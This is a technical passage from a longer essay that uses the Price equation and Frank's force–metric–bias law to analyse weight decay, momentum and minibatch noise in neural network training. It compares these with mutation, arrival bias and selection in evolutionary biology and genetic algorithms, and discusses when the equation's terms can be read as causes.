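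In machine learning, performance is usually an average over the observations, so the curvature stays at 1 however many there are. The parameter comes to rest at 0.909 whether the model trains on ten observations or a million. Bayes' rule would give the same answer if we mistakenly multiplied by the prior once for every observation, since 10/(10 + 10 × 0.1) is also 0.909. To imitate a fixed prior, λ would have to be inversely proportional to the number of observations.

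This preference enters the Price equation differently in the two procedures. In exact updating, the prior sets the starting frequencies of the hypotheses, and the transmission term for θ is zero. The optimizer has only a single vector, with no frequencies to encode the preference, so it applies the preference again at each step through the transmission term.

Weight decay also reduces the influence of past updates over time. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt et al., 2026) cites a result by Wang and Aitchison (2024) that AdamW's parameters are a moving average of its past updates, with a time scale that depends on the weight decay coefficient λ. With a learning rate of η = 0.001, an update loses half of its influence in about 6,900 steps if λ = 0.1 and about 690 if λ = 1. A Kalman filter for a moving object similarly gives older observations less influence, whereas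 exact Bayesian updating of fixed hypotheses keeps the influence of every observation.

### What weight decay does in large models

Weight decay's direct effect on error can be small. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) compares six settings of λ in a language model with 130 million parameters. The validation loss, which measures error on text that the model didn't train on, was 3.112 without decay and 3.100 at λ = 0.1. It was lowest at λ = 0.2, where it was 3.096, about 0.5% below the loss without decay, and it rose to 3.106 at λ = 0.5.

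The best λ also depends on the length of training. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), most runs with λ = 0.5 did better than those with 0.1, except in the longest training, on 16.8 billion tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

Han and colleagues pretrained models of two designs, Llama-2 and OLMo-2, with various values of λ. They then fine-tuned each model by training it further on particular tasks. The table gives the best λ they found for the loss after pretraining and for average performance on six sets of reasoning problems after fine-tuning.

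| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best λ after pretraining | Best λ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five cases, the best weight decay was higher after fine-tuning than before it. For the OLMo-2 model that was trained longer, the loss after pretraining was 2.6088 at λ = 0.1, 2.6208 at 0.3 and 2.7064 at 1.0. Yet the models with λ = 0.3 and 1.0 both did noticeably better after fine-tuning than the one with 0.1.

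The length of the step therefore affects whether this decay looks harmful. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 appears to hurt the model if we measure performance at the end of pretraining, but appears to help if we measure it after fine-tuning. We can't tell from −ηλθ or its size which result to expect.

Han and colleagues suggest several explanations for the improvement. With more decay, a simple classifier could predict a text's sentiment or topic more accurately from the model's internal state, and the gap between training and validation loss narrowed. Stronger decay also simplified the matrices that determine which words in a text influence one another. These changes accompanied the improvement, but the experiments don't establish that they caused it. Each group contained at most ten models. Han and colleagues also caution that the benefit may not outweigh the higher loss in very large models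 trained for a long time.

Engineers also vary decay during training. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that the developers of the largest models are moving from AdamW to Muon, an optimizer that reshapes the momentum of whole matrices of parameters. The paper cites one such model, Inkling from Thinking Machines Lab, which was trained with decay at each step proportional to λη² instead of λη. Decay then weakens faster than the gradient step as η falls. In our quadratic example, if η fell to a tenth of its starting value, this rule would effectively reduce λ from 0.1 to 0.01. The steep parameter would settle at 99% of its best value and the flat one at 50%.

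### Momentum

Momentum replaces the current gradient g with a running average of past gradients:

m_t = (1 − u)g_t + u·m_(t−1)

Δθ_t = ηm_t

With the common setting u = 0.9, the current gradient has a weight of 10%, the previous one 9%, the one before that 8.1%, and so on. A gradient's influence halves about every 6.6 steps. This basic form is *Polyak momentum*, which Frank splits into a force from the current gradient and a bias from the earlier ones:

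Δθ_t = η(1 − u)g_t + ηu·m_(t−1)

Suppose the gradient has been 1 for a long time. The running average is then also 1, so each step is η, as in plain gradient descent. Under Frank's split, 0.1η of the step counts as force and 0.9η as bias, even though all of it came from the slope of performance.

This share depends on how many updates we count as one step. If we count ten updates as one step, most of the gradients that contribute to the movement fall within that step, and only the momentum left over from before it is bias.

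| Updates per step | Share of movement from earlier momentum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 59% |
| 100 | 9% |

The vector follows the same path in all three rows. The bias comes only from counting a gradient in one step and part of its effect in a later step.

### Is momentum related to performance?

Frank divides bias into Cβ, which is associated with performance, and γ, which isn't. He places Polyak momentum entirely in γ but Adam's momentum entirely in Cβ, although both use the same running average.

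In Frank's version of Adam, the metric M contains η times the scaling factors. He sets C equal to M and β equal to u·m_(t−1)/(1 − u), so the update is

Δθ_t = M·g_t + M·u·m_(t−1)/(1 − u) = M·m_t/(1 − u)

If every scaling factor is 1, this is Polyak momentum with a step size ten times as large when u = 0.9. Reducing η by a factor of ten gives exactly the same path, but the momentum part has moved from γ to Cβ.

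We can also do the reverse with the Polyak update. If C is η(1 − u)I and β is u·m_(t−1)/(1 − u), where I is the identity matrix, their product is ηu·m_(t−1), which we previously called γ. So the two classifications differ only in notation.

Unlike Polyak momentum, Adam rescales old gradients with its current scaling factors, so it is natural to write its momentum as a matrix times a vector. But this rescaling doesn't determine whether the momentum is associated with performance, and Frank himself describes Polyak momentum as carrying information about the performance surface.

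Whether momentum helps at a given moment depends on the gradients. With a steady gradient, momentum points in the direction of improvement. But if a vector keeps overshooting, so that the gradient alternates between +1 and −1, the running average settles into alternating between about +0.053 and −0.053. When the gradient is +1, the force is 0.1η and the bias is about −0.047η, so momentum cancels nearly half of the force. Momentum's association with the current gradient is positive in the first case and negative in the second, so the algorithm alone doesn't determine its sign.

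### Velocity as a second character

So far, θ has been the only character. Suppose performance is −θ²/2 and three vectors are at θ = 1, where the gradient is −1. Their running averages differ because they have different histories. With η = 0.1 and u = 0.9, they move as follows.

| Old average m | New average m | Change in θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1 | −0.01 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.1 |
| +1 | +0.8 | +0.08 |

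The third vector moves away from the optimum, even though it has the same gradient as the other two. If we know only θ, the differences look like unexplained bias.

We can instead count the running average as a second character, the vector's velocity, which passes from each step to the next. Its change is

Δm = (1 − u)(g − m)

The velocity update in momentum has the same form as weight decay. At each step, the velocity shrinks by 10% and the current gradient pushes it. The parameter then changes by η times the new velocity. We no longer need the earlier gradients to predict the next step, because the velocity summarizes them.

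Adding this character doesn't empty the transmission term, because both θ and m can still change at each step. But it does show that a complete copy must include velocity as well as θ. If an engineer copies the second vector's θ and resets its velocity to zero, the copy's next step will be −0.01 instead of −0.1. The copying was perfect as measured by θ alone, but the transmission term for velocity includes a change of +1.

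Velocity can also carry a parameter past its optimum. *Momentum in large-batch training* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses momentum on quadratic surfaces like ours, but omits the factor (1 − u). A steady gradient g then eventually produces a step of ηg/(1 − u), which is ten times the plain step when u = 0.9. With u = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the flat parameter (h = 0.01) closes about 1% of its remaining distance to the optimum per step, compared with 0.1% without momentum. The steep parameter (h = 1) swings back and forth across its optimum, and the swings shrink by about 5% per step. Without momentum, its distance from the optimum would shrink by 10% per step.

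*Nesterov momentum* reduces this overshooting by calculating the gradient at the point the velocity alone would reach. In the same example, the steep parameter's swings shrink by 10% per step, while the flat parameter behaves almost as before. Because the force depends on the velocity, it is harder to treat force and bias as separate influences.

### When momentum is worth having

For the flat parameter, momentum has much the same effect as a longer step, so we could describe it by a larger M with no bias. If momentum did nothing else, tuning the step size would make it unnecessary.

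That appears to be nearly true when the *batch*, the set of examples used to calculate each gradient, is small. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which calculates gradients from random batches. Each batch was one text sequence, and they used no momentum or weight decay, so b was zero. The model performed on par with one trained using AdamW at a batch size of 512. The comparison somewhat favoured SGD, because they tried four step sizes for it but used standard settings for AdamW. When they tuned both on a model with 124 million parameters, SGD did slightly worse.

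Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) found in *Is your batch size the problem?* that momentum became crucial for both SGD and Adam as the batch size grew. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on 1.3 billion tokens at batch sizes of 64, 256 and 1,024. They tested several momentum settings, including none, without weight decay.

Even with momentum, SGD fell further behind Adam when the batch size rose from 64 to 256. At 64, the best SGD run reached a perplexity of 30.76 and the best Adam run 28.77 (lower perplexity means the model predicts text better). At 256, the figures were 33.08 and 28.20. All of these runs used momentum, so the gap doesn't measure momentum's benefit. The rescaling in M is a more likely source of the gap.

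With a fixed amount of data, the optimizer takes a sixteenth as many steps at a batch size of 1,024 as at 64, so each step has to be longer to cover the same distance. Marek and colleagues argue that long steps overshoot in steep directions and that momentum helps by averaging out the resulting oscillations. Short steps don't overshoot, so momentum has little to average out.

*ScheduleFree+* (2026) supports the view that step size determines whether momentum helps. At a batch size of 0.5 million tokens, training reached the same loss with or without momentum when the step size was small. As the step size increased, training without momentum got worse and then diverged, while training with it remained stable.

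Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory. In their model, Polyak momentum preserves the best small-batch result at much larger batch sizes but doesn't improve it. In one setting, a thousandfold increase in data raises the largest efficient batch size about fivefold with plain SGD and about seventyfold with Polyak momentum. Nesterov momentum can also improve the result at large batch sizes, because it amplifies gradient noise less.

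Wang and colleagues tested these predictions by training ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. After tuning, Polyak momentum reached about the same best error as plain SGD but maintained it over a wider range of batch sizes, and Nesterov momentum did better than both at large batch sizes. These results agreed qualitatively with the predictions. Wang and colleagues left testing them on the pretraining of large language models to future work.

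## Is exploration hidden in the term?

The remaining part of the force–metric–bias law is the noise ξ. It averages zero, so it does not change the expected update, but Frank credits it with letting an algorithm explore. *Exploration* here means producing variants that are not yet present. Mutation plays a similar role in biology by supplying the variants that selection acts on. Because the transmission term is an average, it can stay at zero while a process explores constantly.

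### Changes that cancel in the average

Suppose the two parents with character values 1 and 3 leave two and six offspring, respectively. Half of each parent's offspring mutate upwards by 0.5 and half downwards by the same amount. The offspring have the values 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, none of which existed before. But the changes cancel within each family, so Δz is zero for both parents and E(wΔz) is also zero. The mean rises from 2 to 2.5, as it would have without mutation.

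To see the variation that such mutations add, we can change the character, which can itself be a squared deviation, as Frank points out in his article on selection and transmission. Let y be the squared distance from the parents' mean, (z − z̄)². If offspring differ from their parent by a random amount e, their average squared distance is

(z − z̄)² + 2(z − z̄) × (average of e) + (average of e²)

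When mutation is as likely to go up as down by any given amount, the middle part vanishes and the last part is the variance of the mutations, v. If v is the same for every parent, the Price equation becomes

**Δȳ = Cov(w, y)/w̄ + v**

The transmission term is now the *mutational variance*, the variance that mutation adds each generation. In the example, both parents are at a distance of 1 from the mean, so the selection term is zero. The mutations have a variance of 0.25, so the average squared distance rises from 1 to 1.25.

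The offspring's variance around their own mean is 1.25 − 0.5² = 1, the same as the parents'. Selection alone would have lowered it to 0.75 by making one line more common, but mutation added 0.25. The cloud of parameter vectors that stays at its optimum is in a similar balance if the character is θ².

Squared distance measures spread, which isn't quite the same as novelty. Suppose that 90% of a population has z = 0 and 10% has z = 1, and a tenth of the offspring of each type switch to the other value. The average squared distance from the old mean rises from 0.09 to 0.154, although no new variant has appeared.

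We can count novelty directly by giving each member a character value of 1 if its type was absent among the parents and 0 otherwise. All the parents then have 0, so the selection term is zero and the transmission term is the share of new variants. This share is 1 in the example with two parents and 0 in the population that only switches between existing values. Exact Bayesian updating of fixed hypotheses also gives 0. But plain gradient descent gives 1 at every step until it stops moving, because each step produces a new vector. Counting new variants therefore doesn't distinguish a blind search from one that follows a slope, and it ignores whether the new variants are any good.

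### Minibatch noise

In stochastic gradient descent, *minibatch noise* is the difference between the gradient for a random batch of data (a *minibatch*) and the gradient for the whole data set. The noise averages zero across minibatches, and its variance is inversely proportional to the minibatch size.

Suppose that performance is −θ²/2, the step size is 0.1 and the noise has a variance of 1. Each step is then

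θ′ = 0.9θ + 0.1ξ

Each step, the gradient multiplies the variance of θ by 0.81, and the noise adds 0.1² × 1 = 0.01. The variance V settles where 0.19V = 0.01, so V ≈ 0.053. From then on, the gradient removes as much variance as the noise adds. Similarly, in a Kalman filter at steady state, measurement removes the variance that random movement adds.

A single vector has no variance at any one moment, so V is the variance either across many independent runs at the same moment or within one run over a long time. If we treat many runs as a population, the selection term is zero, as it was for the three vectors trained side by side. The noise adds 0.01 and the gradient removes 0.01, but both changes belong to the transmission term, so that term is zero even with θ² as the character. When we used squared distance for the cloud of copied vectors, mutation showed up in the transmission term only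 because the opposing change came from selection.

*Langevin search* deliberately adds noise. In Frank's version, each step is ηM∇U plus a random vector with covariance 2ηM, so the search moves further in directions where M is large. With M = 1 and η = 0.1, the noise adds a variance of 0.2 per step, and V settles at 1.05. As η shrinks, V approaches 1, the variance of a bell curve proportional to e^U. If U is the logarithm of a posterior, a long run visits each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability, so the positions of a single vector over time can represent the whole posterior distribution.

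Ordinary minibatch noise doesn't do this. The step size multiplies the noise as well as the gradient, so the variance the noise adds scales with η². At η = 0.01, V is only 0.005, and it approaches zero as the steps get smaller.

### Where the noise term comes from

Frank derives Mf and b from the two terms of the Price equation, but he adds ξ by hand. Those two terms already account for the whole change in the mean, including any change due to chance, so they leave nothing for ξ to account for. Suppose θ is 1 and the minibatch noise is +0.5. The vector moves by 0.1 × (−1 + 0.5) = −0.05. In the Price equation, the transmission term is −0.05, whereas Frank's law divides the step into a force of −0.1 and noise of +0.05. To make that division, we need to know what the step would have been on average, which we can't tell from a single step.

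Rice (2008), in *A stochastic version of the Price equation*, includes chance from the start. He treats fitness and the character of future offspring as random variables, and derives the expected change in the mean:

Expected Δz̄ = Cov(z, Ω̂) + Cov(δ̂, Ω̂) + Ave[covᵢ(δ, Ω)] + Ave(δ̂)

Here Ω is a parent's relative fitness, δ is the average difference between its offspring and itself, a hat marks an expected value, and Ave is an average over the population. The third term, which has no counterpart in Price's formula, uses the covariance between δ and Ω across one parent's possible futures.

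Suppose that every parent in a large population leaves either one offspring or three, with equal probability. A single offspring matches its parent in size, but in a brood of three, each is 0.5 smaller than the parent because there is less food. The expected δ is −0.25. Large broods also contribute more offspring to the next generation, which adds −0.125 through the within-parent covariance. The expected transmission term is the sum of these, −0.375.

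Rice's equation also shows that chance can shift a mean without any bias in inheritance. Suppose a population has one member of type A, which always leaves one offspring, and one of type B, which leaves none or two with equal probability. Both leave one offspring on average, but B's frequency goes from 1/2 to either 0 or 2/3, which averages 1/3. Rice derives a general tendency towards types with less variable fitness. This tendency is weaker in larger populations if members' numbers of offspring vary independently.

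Chance can strengthen selection too. In another of Rice's examples, one type leaves 0 or 1 offspring and the other leaves 1 or 2, again with equal probability. In a population with one member of each type, the second type's frequency rises by 7/24 on average, compared with 6/24 in an infinite population.

These effects all concern the expected mean. Unbiased mutations still cancel in δ̂, so Rice's equation for z hides exploration just as Price's does.

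### The upper tail

Even the variance of offspring can poorly predict what a population will find. Suppose the character is fitness and all parents have a fitness of 1. The table compares three ways their offspring might differ from them.

| Changes in fitness | Average | Variance | Best offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lose 0.01 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 99% lose 0.0202, 1% gain 1 | −0.01 | 0.0103 | 2 |
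| 99% gain 0.0002, 1% lose 1.02 (fitness floored at zero) | −0.01 | about 0.010 | 1.0002 |

The transmission term is about −0.01 in all three rows, and the second and third rows also have nearly the same variance. In the third row, the 1% die, since fitness can't fall below zero. But if the offspring of the second population then breed true, selection raises the share of the best type from 1% to about 93% in ten rounds, and average fitness nearly doubles. The third population has almost nothing to gain, because its variance comes from the 1% that die.

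Researchers in evolutionary computation met this problem when trying to explain why *genetic algorithms* work. These programs keep a population of candidate solutions, copy the better ones, and alter or combine the copies. The usual explanation was John Holland's Schema Theorem of 1975, according to which patterns shared by above-average candidates become more common. Altenberg objected in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem* (1995) that this doesn't show whether the algorithm searches well. If only one candidate out of an enormous number is any good and the population already contains it, its patterns spread as the theorem predicts, but recombining it with other candidates will mostly produce more bad ones.

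Altenberg's remedy was to change the character to one that equals 1 if a candidate's fitness is above a chosen threshold and 0 if it isn't. The population average is then the share of candidates in the upper tail, and the Price equation describes how that share changes. With a threshold of 1.5, the three populations in the table have transmission terms of 0, 0.01 and 0. These values depend on the threshold. At 1.0001, the third population's term would be 0.99.

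Altenberg also compared the result with random search. Suppose that random search beats the threshold 0.1% of the time, and that the population consists of equal numbers of weak and strong parents. The weak parents have a relative fitness of 0.5, and 0.1% of their offspring beat the threshold. The strong parents have a relative fitness of 1.5, and 2.1% of their offspring do. In the next generation, 1.6% of candidates beat the threshold, which divides into

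- 0.1% from random search;
- 1.0% because these parents' offspring are better than random candidates on average;
- 0.5% because the parents with better offspring also have more of them.

The algorithm outperforms random search only if the last two parts add up to more than zero. (Altenberg's own formula uses pairs of parents.)

A high correlation between the fitness of parents and offspring isn't enough for a population to keep improving. In one of Altenberg's constructed cases, offspring always have the average fitness of their two parents. The correlation is perfect, but no offspring can be fitter than the best member of the first generation. In another case, the average fitness of offspring is the same for all parents, so the correlation is zero. The population still keeps improving, because fitter parents have more variable offspring, and so a constant proportion of offspring are fitter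 than their parents, up to a limit. Altenberg conjectured that performance depends mainly on how quickly the chance of producing fitter offspring declines as the parents get fitter.

### Tracking crossover and mutation during a run

Genetic algorithms usually alter candidates with more than one operator. *Crossover* combines parts of two parents, and *mutation* changes values at random. *Visualizing Evolvability with Price's Equation* (Potter, Bassett and De Jong, 2003) extends the equation to separate each operator's contribution. The method measures offspring before and after each operator acts, so the contributions add up to the transmission term.

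*Looking Under the EA Hood with Price's Equation* (Bassett, Potter and De Jong, 2004) used this method on a search for the highest point of a function with 30 variables. The function has many peaks, and a search can get trapped at the second-highest, which is far from the highest. Each generation had 500 parents and 1,000 offspring. In 100 runs, mutation added random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 to every variable. In another 100, the algorithm adapted the standard deviations during the run. Both versions appeared to reach the optimum consistently, but the one with fixed standard deviations was faster.

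With fixed mutation, the average effects of crossover and mutation on fitness were both close to zero, and selection seemed to account for all the change in fitness. But in the early generations the standard deviation of crossover's effect was about as large as selection's average contribution, while mutation's effect varied little. Bassett and colleagues concluded that crossover contributed more to the search, and that mutation probably did little more than local hill climbing.

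Adaptive mutation reduced fitness much more on average than fixed mutation did, so it was the more harmful operator judged by the transmission term. But its effects also varied more, so an offspring one standard deviation above the average still gained from mutation. Adaptive mutation contributed more to exploration than fixed mutation did.

This extra exploration didn't speed up the search. Crossover's effects remained highly variable until about generation 50, which Bassett and colleagues attribute to crossover having to repair the damage from mutation. The same pattern could also arise if mutation kept the population diverse for longer, giving crossover more to combine.

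A standard deviation also describes the best offspring well only if the effects follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, and Bassett and colleagues warn that they don't always. In a later paper, *Applying Price's Equation to Survival Selection*, they calculated the upper tails instead, arguing that practitioners care about the best candidates rather than the average.

### Which variant arrives first

The upper tail shows how good new variants are, but when good variants are scarce, the order in which they arrive can also decide the outcome. Suppose that in a population of 100,000 bacteria, either of two mutations, A or B, would raise fitness by 5%. A occurs once in 100 million births and B once in a billion, so an A mutant appears about once in 1,000 generations. Most new mutants die out by chance, even beneficial ones, and only about a tenth of the A or B mutants would spread. A successful A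 therefore arrives about once in 10,000 generations, and a successful B once in 100,000.

A successful mutant takes over the population within a few hundred generations, usually before a rival arrives. A therefore wins about ten times out of eleven, although B is just as good. Mutation rates thus affect which variants selection can act on, which is called *arrival bias*.

If the character is the frequency of A, the transmission term averages 10⁻⁸ per generation while A is absent. It is zero in most generations and 10⁻⁵ in the rare one when a mutant appears. Selection then produces almost all of the rise from 10⁻⁵ to 1. The tenfold difference in mutation rates still usually determines the winner, so comparing the sizes of the terms would understate the importance of mutation.

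The sizes of the two terms depend on the length of the step. If we count the whole episode as one step, from before A appears until it has taken over, none of the ancestors have A and all of the descendants do. The selection term is then zero, because the ancestors don't differ in the character, and the transmission term is 1.

Arrival bias can favour the worse variant. If B raised fitness by 10% instead of 5%, its mutants would be about twice as likely to spread as A's but still ten times rarer, so A would win about five times out of six. In a population of 100 billion, however, both mutants would appear in every generation. B would overtake A within about 50 generations and go on to win.

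An experiment with bacteria tested the effect by changing a mutation rate without changing the protein. In *A mutational hotspot that determines highly repeatable evolution can be built and broken by silent genetic changes* (2021), strains that couldn't swim evolved the ability again. One strain did so through the same single-letter change in a gene called *ntrB* in more than 95% of cases. Six silent changes near that site, which altered the DNA but not the protein it encodes, reduced that share to 0%. In a related strain, the reverse changes raised the share from 0% to 80%. Since the protein stayed the same, a difference in the mutation's benefit is unlikely to explain these results.

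A hotspot like this is an extreme case, but milder mutation biases also affect adaptation. DNA mutations that replace one letter with another are either *transitions*, which exchange chemically similar letters, or *transversions*. Each letter has one possible transition and two possible transversions, but transitions occur at a higher rate. In *Mutational Biases Influence Parallel Adaptation*, Stoltzfus and McCandlish (2017) collected protein changes that had evolved more than once, in nature or in the laboratory, and had apparently helped organisms adapt. Transitions were much more common among these changes than they would be if mutation bias had no effect. According to the review *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution*, the most common result of adaptation is often a beneficial variant that mutation produces unusually often, rather than the fittest variant.

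*Mutational hotspots lead to robust but suboptimal adaptive outcomes in certain environments* reports that a hotspot can speed up adaptation by giving quick access to a useful mutation, but can also keep a population from finding fitter alternatives. A persistent mutation bias may also use up the beneficial mutations it favours. To study this, Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025), in *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*, made strains of *E. coli* whose single-letter mutations ranged from 97% transitions to 98% transversions, compared with about 54% transitions in the ordinary strain. They were testing a theory which predicts that reversing a bias gives a population access to more beneficial mutations, because the population then samples changes that rarely occurred in its ancestors.

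### Does gradient noise explore?

Minibatch noise can take a vector to places that the exact gradient would never reach. Suppose a vector sits near a local optimum at θ = 0, and a better region begins at θ = 1. With a variance of V = 0.053, θ is above 1 on about one step in 150,000, if the noise follows a bell curve and the curvature stays the same that far out. Halving the batch size doubles V without changing the average position, and θ is then above 1 on about one step in 1,000, which is about 150 times as often.

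Frank argues that when noise dominates the gradient, the path of a single vector over time acts like a population spread over the performance surface. This reasonably describes where the vector goes. In our example, lowering the curvature from 1 to 0.01 would raise V from 0.053 to about 5, so the vector would wander about ten times as far along a flat direction.

But a population also keeps several variants at once and copies the better ones. When a bacterium mutates, its relatives still carry the old gene, whereas noise that moves a single vector erases the old one unless somebody has saved it, and a bad step remains until later steps undo it. The mutation-and-acceptance search of Whitelam and colleagues is closer to biology here, because it tests each random change and can return to the old network.

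Noise may also affect which solutions a vector can settle on. A *flat minimum* is a low point of the loss from which it rises slowly in every direction. Many researchers have suggested that solutions at such minima perform better on new data. If new data shift the low point by 0.1, for example, the loss rises by 0.005 where the curvature is 1 and by 0.5 where it is 100.

Suppose that a minimum at θ = 0 has an average curvature of 12, but half of the minibatches have a curvature of 24 and the other half 0. With η = 0.1, the exact gradient multiplies θ by −0.2 at each step, so θ quickly converges to 0. A minibatch step either leaves θ unchanged or multiplies it by −1.4, so θ moves away from 0. If the curvatures were 0 and 2 instead, each minibatch step would multiply θ by 1 or 0.8, and θ would converge to 0.

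The average change in θ is −1.2θ with or without minibatch noise, so the transmission term for θ is the same in both cases. With θ² as the character, the term is −0.96θ² for the exact gradient and +0.48θ² for minibatches. The noise acts more like a filter than like mutation, because it removes vectors from minima where the minibatches disagree strongly.

But flatness depends on the choice of character. If we replace θ with φ = θ/10, a curvature of 1 becomes a curvature of 100, although the model makes the same predictions. A link between flatness and performance on new data therefore needs a measure of flatness that doesn't change with the units of the parameters.

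Recent experiments with batch size give mixed support to the idea that noise is useful. Marek and colleagues trained models successfully with batches of a single text sequence, which shows that very noisy gradients needn't be an obstacle, but not that the noise helped.

In experiments by Srećković and colleagues, raising the batch size from 64 to 256 made SGD worse but Adam slightly better. If the smaller batches had helped mainly through exploration, we would expect Adam to get worse too. The larger batches also meant fewer steps, which could explain SGD's decline even if the reduction in noise had no effect.

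The results of Wang and colleagues suggest that noise is harmful. Their theory uses quadratic surfaces, which have no local optima to escape from, so exploration couldn't have helped. But Nesterov momentum, which amplifies noise less, also had an advantage in their image-recognition network, whose surface is more complicated. To separate the effect of exploration from that of the number of steps, an experiment would have to vary the noise while holding the step size and the number of updates fixed, and compare the results on new data.

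## Can bias be read off the term?

Besides hiding exploration, the transmission term can mix changes that depend on a parent's success with changes that don't. One line of algebra separates the two, but finding the cause of either requires assumptions beyond the algebra.

### Directed and indifferent change

The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

**E(wΔz) = Cov(w, Δz) + w̄E(Δz)**

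With fitness scaled to average 1, these are the parts Cβ and γ of Frank's bias. The first measures *directed change*, which is change in transmission correlated with success. It would be positive, for example, if parents owed their success to a skill they had learned and passed on. The second is the plain average, not weighted by success.

The table shows the split for the two parents from the first worked example, A with one offspring and B with three. All values are divided by w̄.

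| Change in A's offspring | Change in B's offspring | Directed part | Indifferent part | Transmission term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0 | +0.125 | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.125 | −0.25 | −0.375 |
| −0.9 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

In the last row, two opposed biases cancel, so the term is zero even though no offspring matches its parent. The term would also be zero if every offspring were an exact copy.

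The directed part can be positive even when nothing improved. In the second row, it is positive only because the decline happened in the line with fewer offspring.

The correlation can also come from the choice of character. In the earlier example of good and bad seasons, the visible trait rises by 0.5 in A's line and falls by 0.5 in B's. These changes average zero, so the whole transmission term of −0.25 is directed. Frank derives the general case, in which a parent's trait is g + ε and only g passes to the offspring. Then Δz is −ε and E(wΔz) is −Cov(w, ε). B had more offspring and a trait value partly due to luck, but its success didn't affect how the trait was inherited. The correlation disappears if we measure the breeding value instead.

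### Parents without offspring

The plain average of Δz includes parents who leave no offspring, even though their Δz has no observed value. In a numerical version of Frank's earlier example of sick parents, everyone in the population has z = 1. The healthy half leave two offspring each, also with z = 1. The sick half leave none, but any offspring they had would have had z = 0.

The average is 1 in both generations. The standard Price equation gives zero for selection, because all the parents have the same z, and zero for transmission, because the only offspring are unchanged. The alternative partition is

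Δz̄ = Cov(w, z′)/w̄ + E(Δz)

It moves the directed part of transmission into the selection term. Here it gives +0.5 for selection and −0.5 for bias.

According to Frank, the philosopher Samir Okasha strongly favoured the alternative because it puts all the effects of fitness in the first term, so the second describes only transmission. In the standard version, w appears in both terms, so a change in the strength of selection can also change the transmission term. Frank replies that both versions are useful. The plain average is easier to calculate when a biased mutation process is independent of fitness, but it includes the sick parents' hypothetical bias. Okasha and Otsuka add that the alternative's selection term contains z′ and so depends on transmission.

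In the standard partition, the frequencies change first and the characters second, while in the alternative the characters change first. Suppose the sick parents conceive two offspring each, with z = 0, and these offspring die young. If we count at conception, transmission has lowered the average from 1 to 0.5. If we count again after the deaths, selection has raised it back to 1. Applied to these two shorter steps, the standard equation gives the same −0.5 and +0.5 as the alternative. If the sick parents never conceive, the population never has an average of 0.5.

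The alternative also depends on what we assume about individuals with no offspring. Price set their Δz to zero, and Okasha and Otsuka compare this convention with two others. To see the difference, suppose that the healthy parents' offspring now have trait values 0.1 lower than their parents'.

| Assumed change for childless parents | Selection, Cov(w, z′)/w̄ | Bias, E(Δz) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
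| None | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.1 |
| Same as the population average | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| What their offspring would have shown | +0.45 | −0.55 | −0.1 |

The standard equation gives 0 and −0.1 in all three cases, because it multiplies the unknown change by a fitness of zero. In the population form of Frank's law, the convention doesn't affect b either, but it does affect how b is divided into Cβ and γ whenever some vectors leave no copies. For causal questions, Okasha and Otsuka prefer the change that the offspring would have shown, although nobody can observe it.

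### When do the terms name causes?

Okasha and Otsuka measure what a process contributed by asking how the total change would have differed without it. Without transmission bias, Δz would be zero for every parent, so the bias contributed E(wΔz)/w̄. Without selection, every parent would leave the average number of offspring and the total change would be E(Δz), so selection contributed Cov(w, z′)/w̄.

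With the original sick parents, removing the bias changes nothing, since they still leave no offspring. Removing selection lets them breed, which lowers the average to 0.5, so selection raised it by 0.5. The standard equation therefore gives the correct effect of bias, and the alternative gives that of selection. The two effects don't add up to the total change of zero, because both include the directed part, Cov(w, Δz)/w̄.

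They add up only when the directed part is zero. According to Okasha and Otsuka, the most favourable case is a large population in which every parent has offspring and only mutation and sampling error cause bias.

Even this reasoning assumes that the number of offspring doesn't affect Δz, because we equalize the numbers of offspring and leave Δz alone. The assumption fails in the earlier example of large broods, whose members were smaller for lack of food.

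Okasha and Otsuka set out such assumptions in a *causal graph*, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In their basic graph, a parent's character affects both its fitness and the character of its offspring, and no other cause links the two. The change in the average is then

Δz̄ = S·h² + E(Δz)

where S is Cov(w, z)/w̄ and h² is the *heritability*, the slope of the offspring's character on the parent's. In the example of good and bad seasons, S is 0.5, h² is 0.5 and E(Δz) is zero, which gives the correct change of 0.25. Without the last term, this is the *breeder's equation*, which breeders use to predict the result of selecting animals or plants.

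Under this graph, we could in principle change any one of S, h² and E(Δz) without changing the other two, so each represents a distinct causal process. But S and h² are multiplied together, so it makes no sense to ask how much of the 0.25 is due to S and how much to h².

This interpretation can fail under a different graph. Suppose that a gene raises fertility and also makes its carriers move to an area where high radiation lowers their survival and causes mutations. The move affects selection, heritability and bias, so the terms no longer represent separate causes. We could not determine from the Price equation which graph was correct.

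The choice of units can mislead us in a similar way. If fast deer survive better than slow deer whatever herd they belong to, herds with a higher proportion of fast deer will tend to grow more. With herds as the units, the selection term is positive, even though the herd has no effect on a deer's survival.

### Common causes

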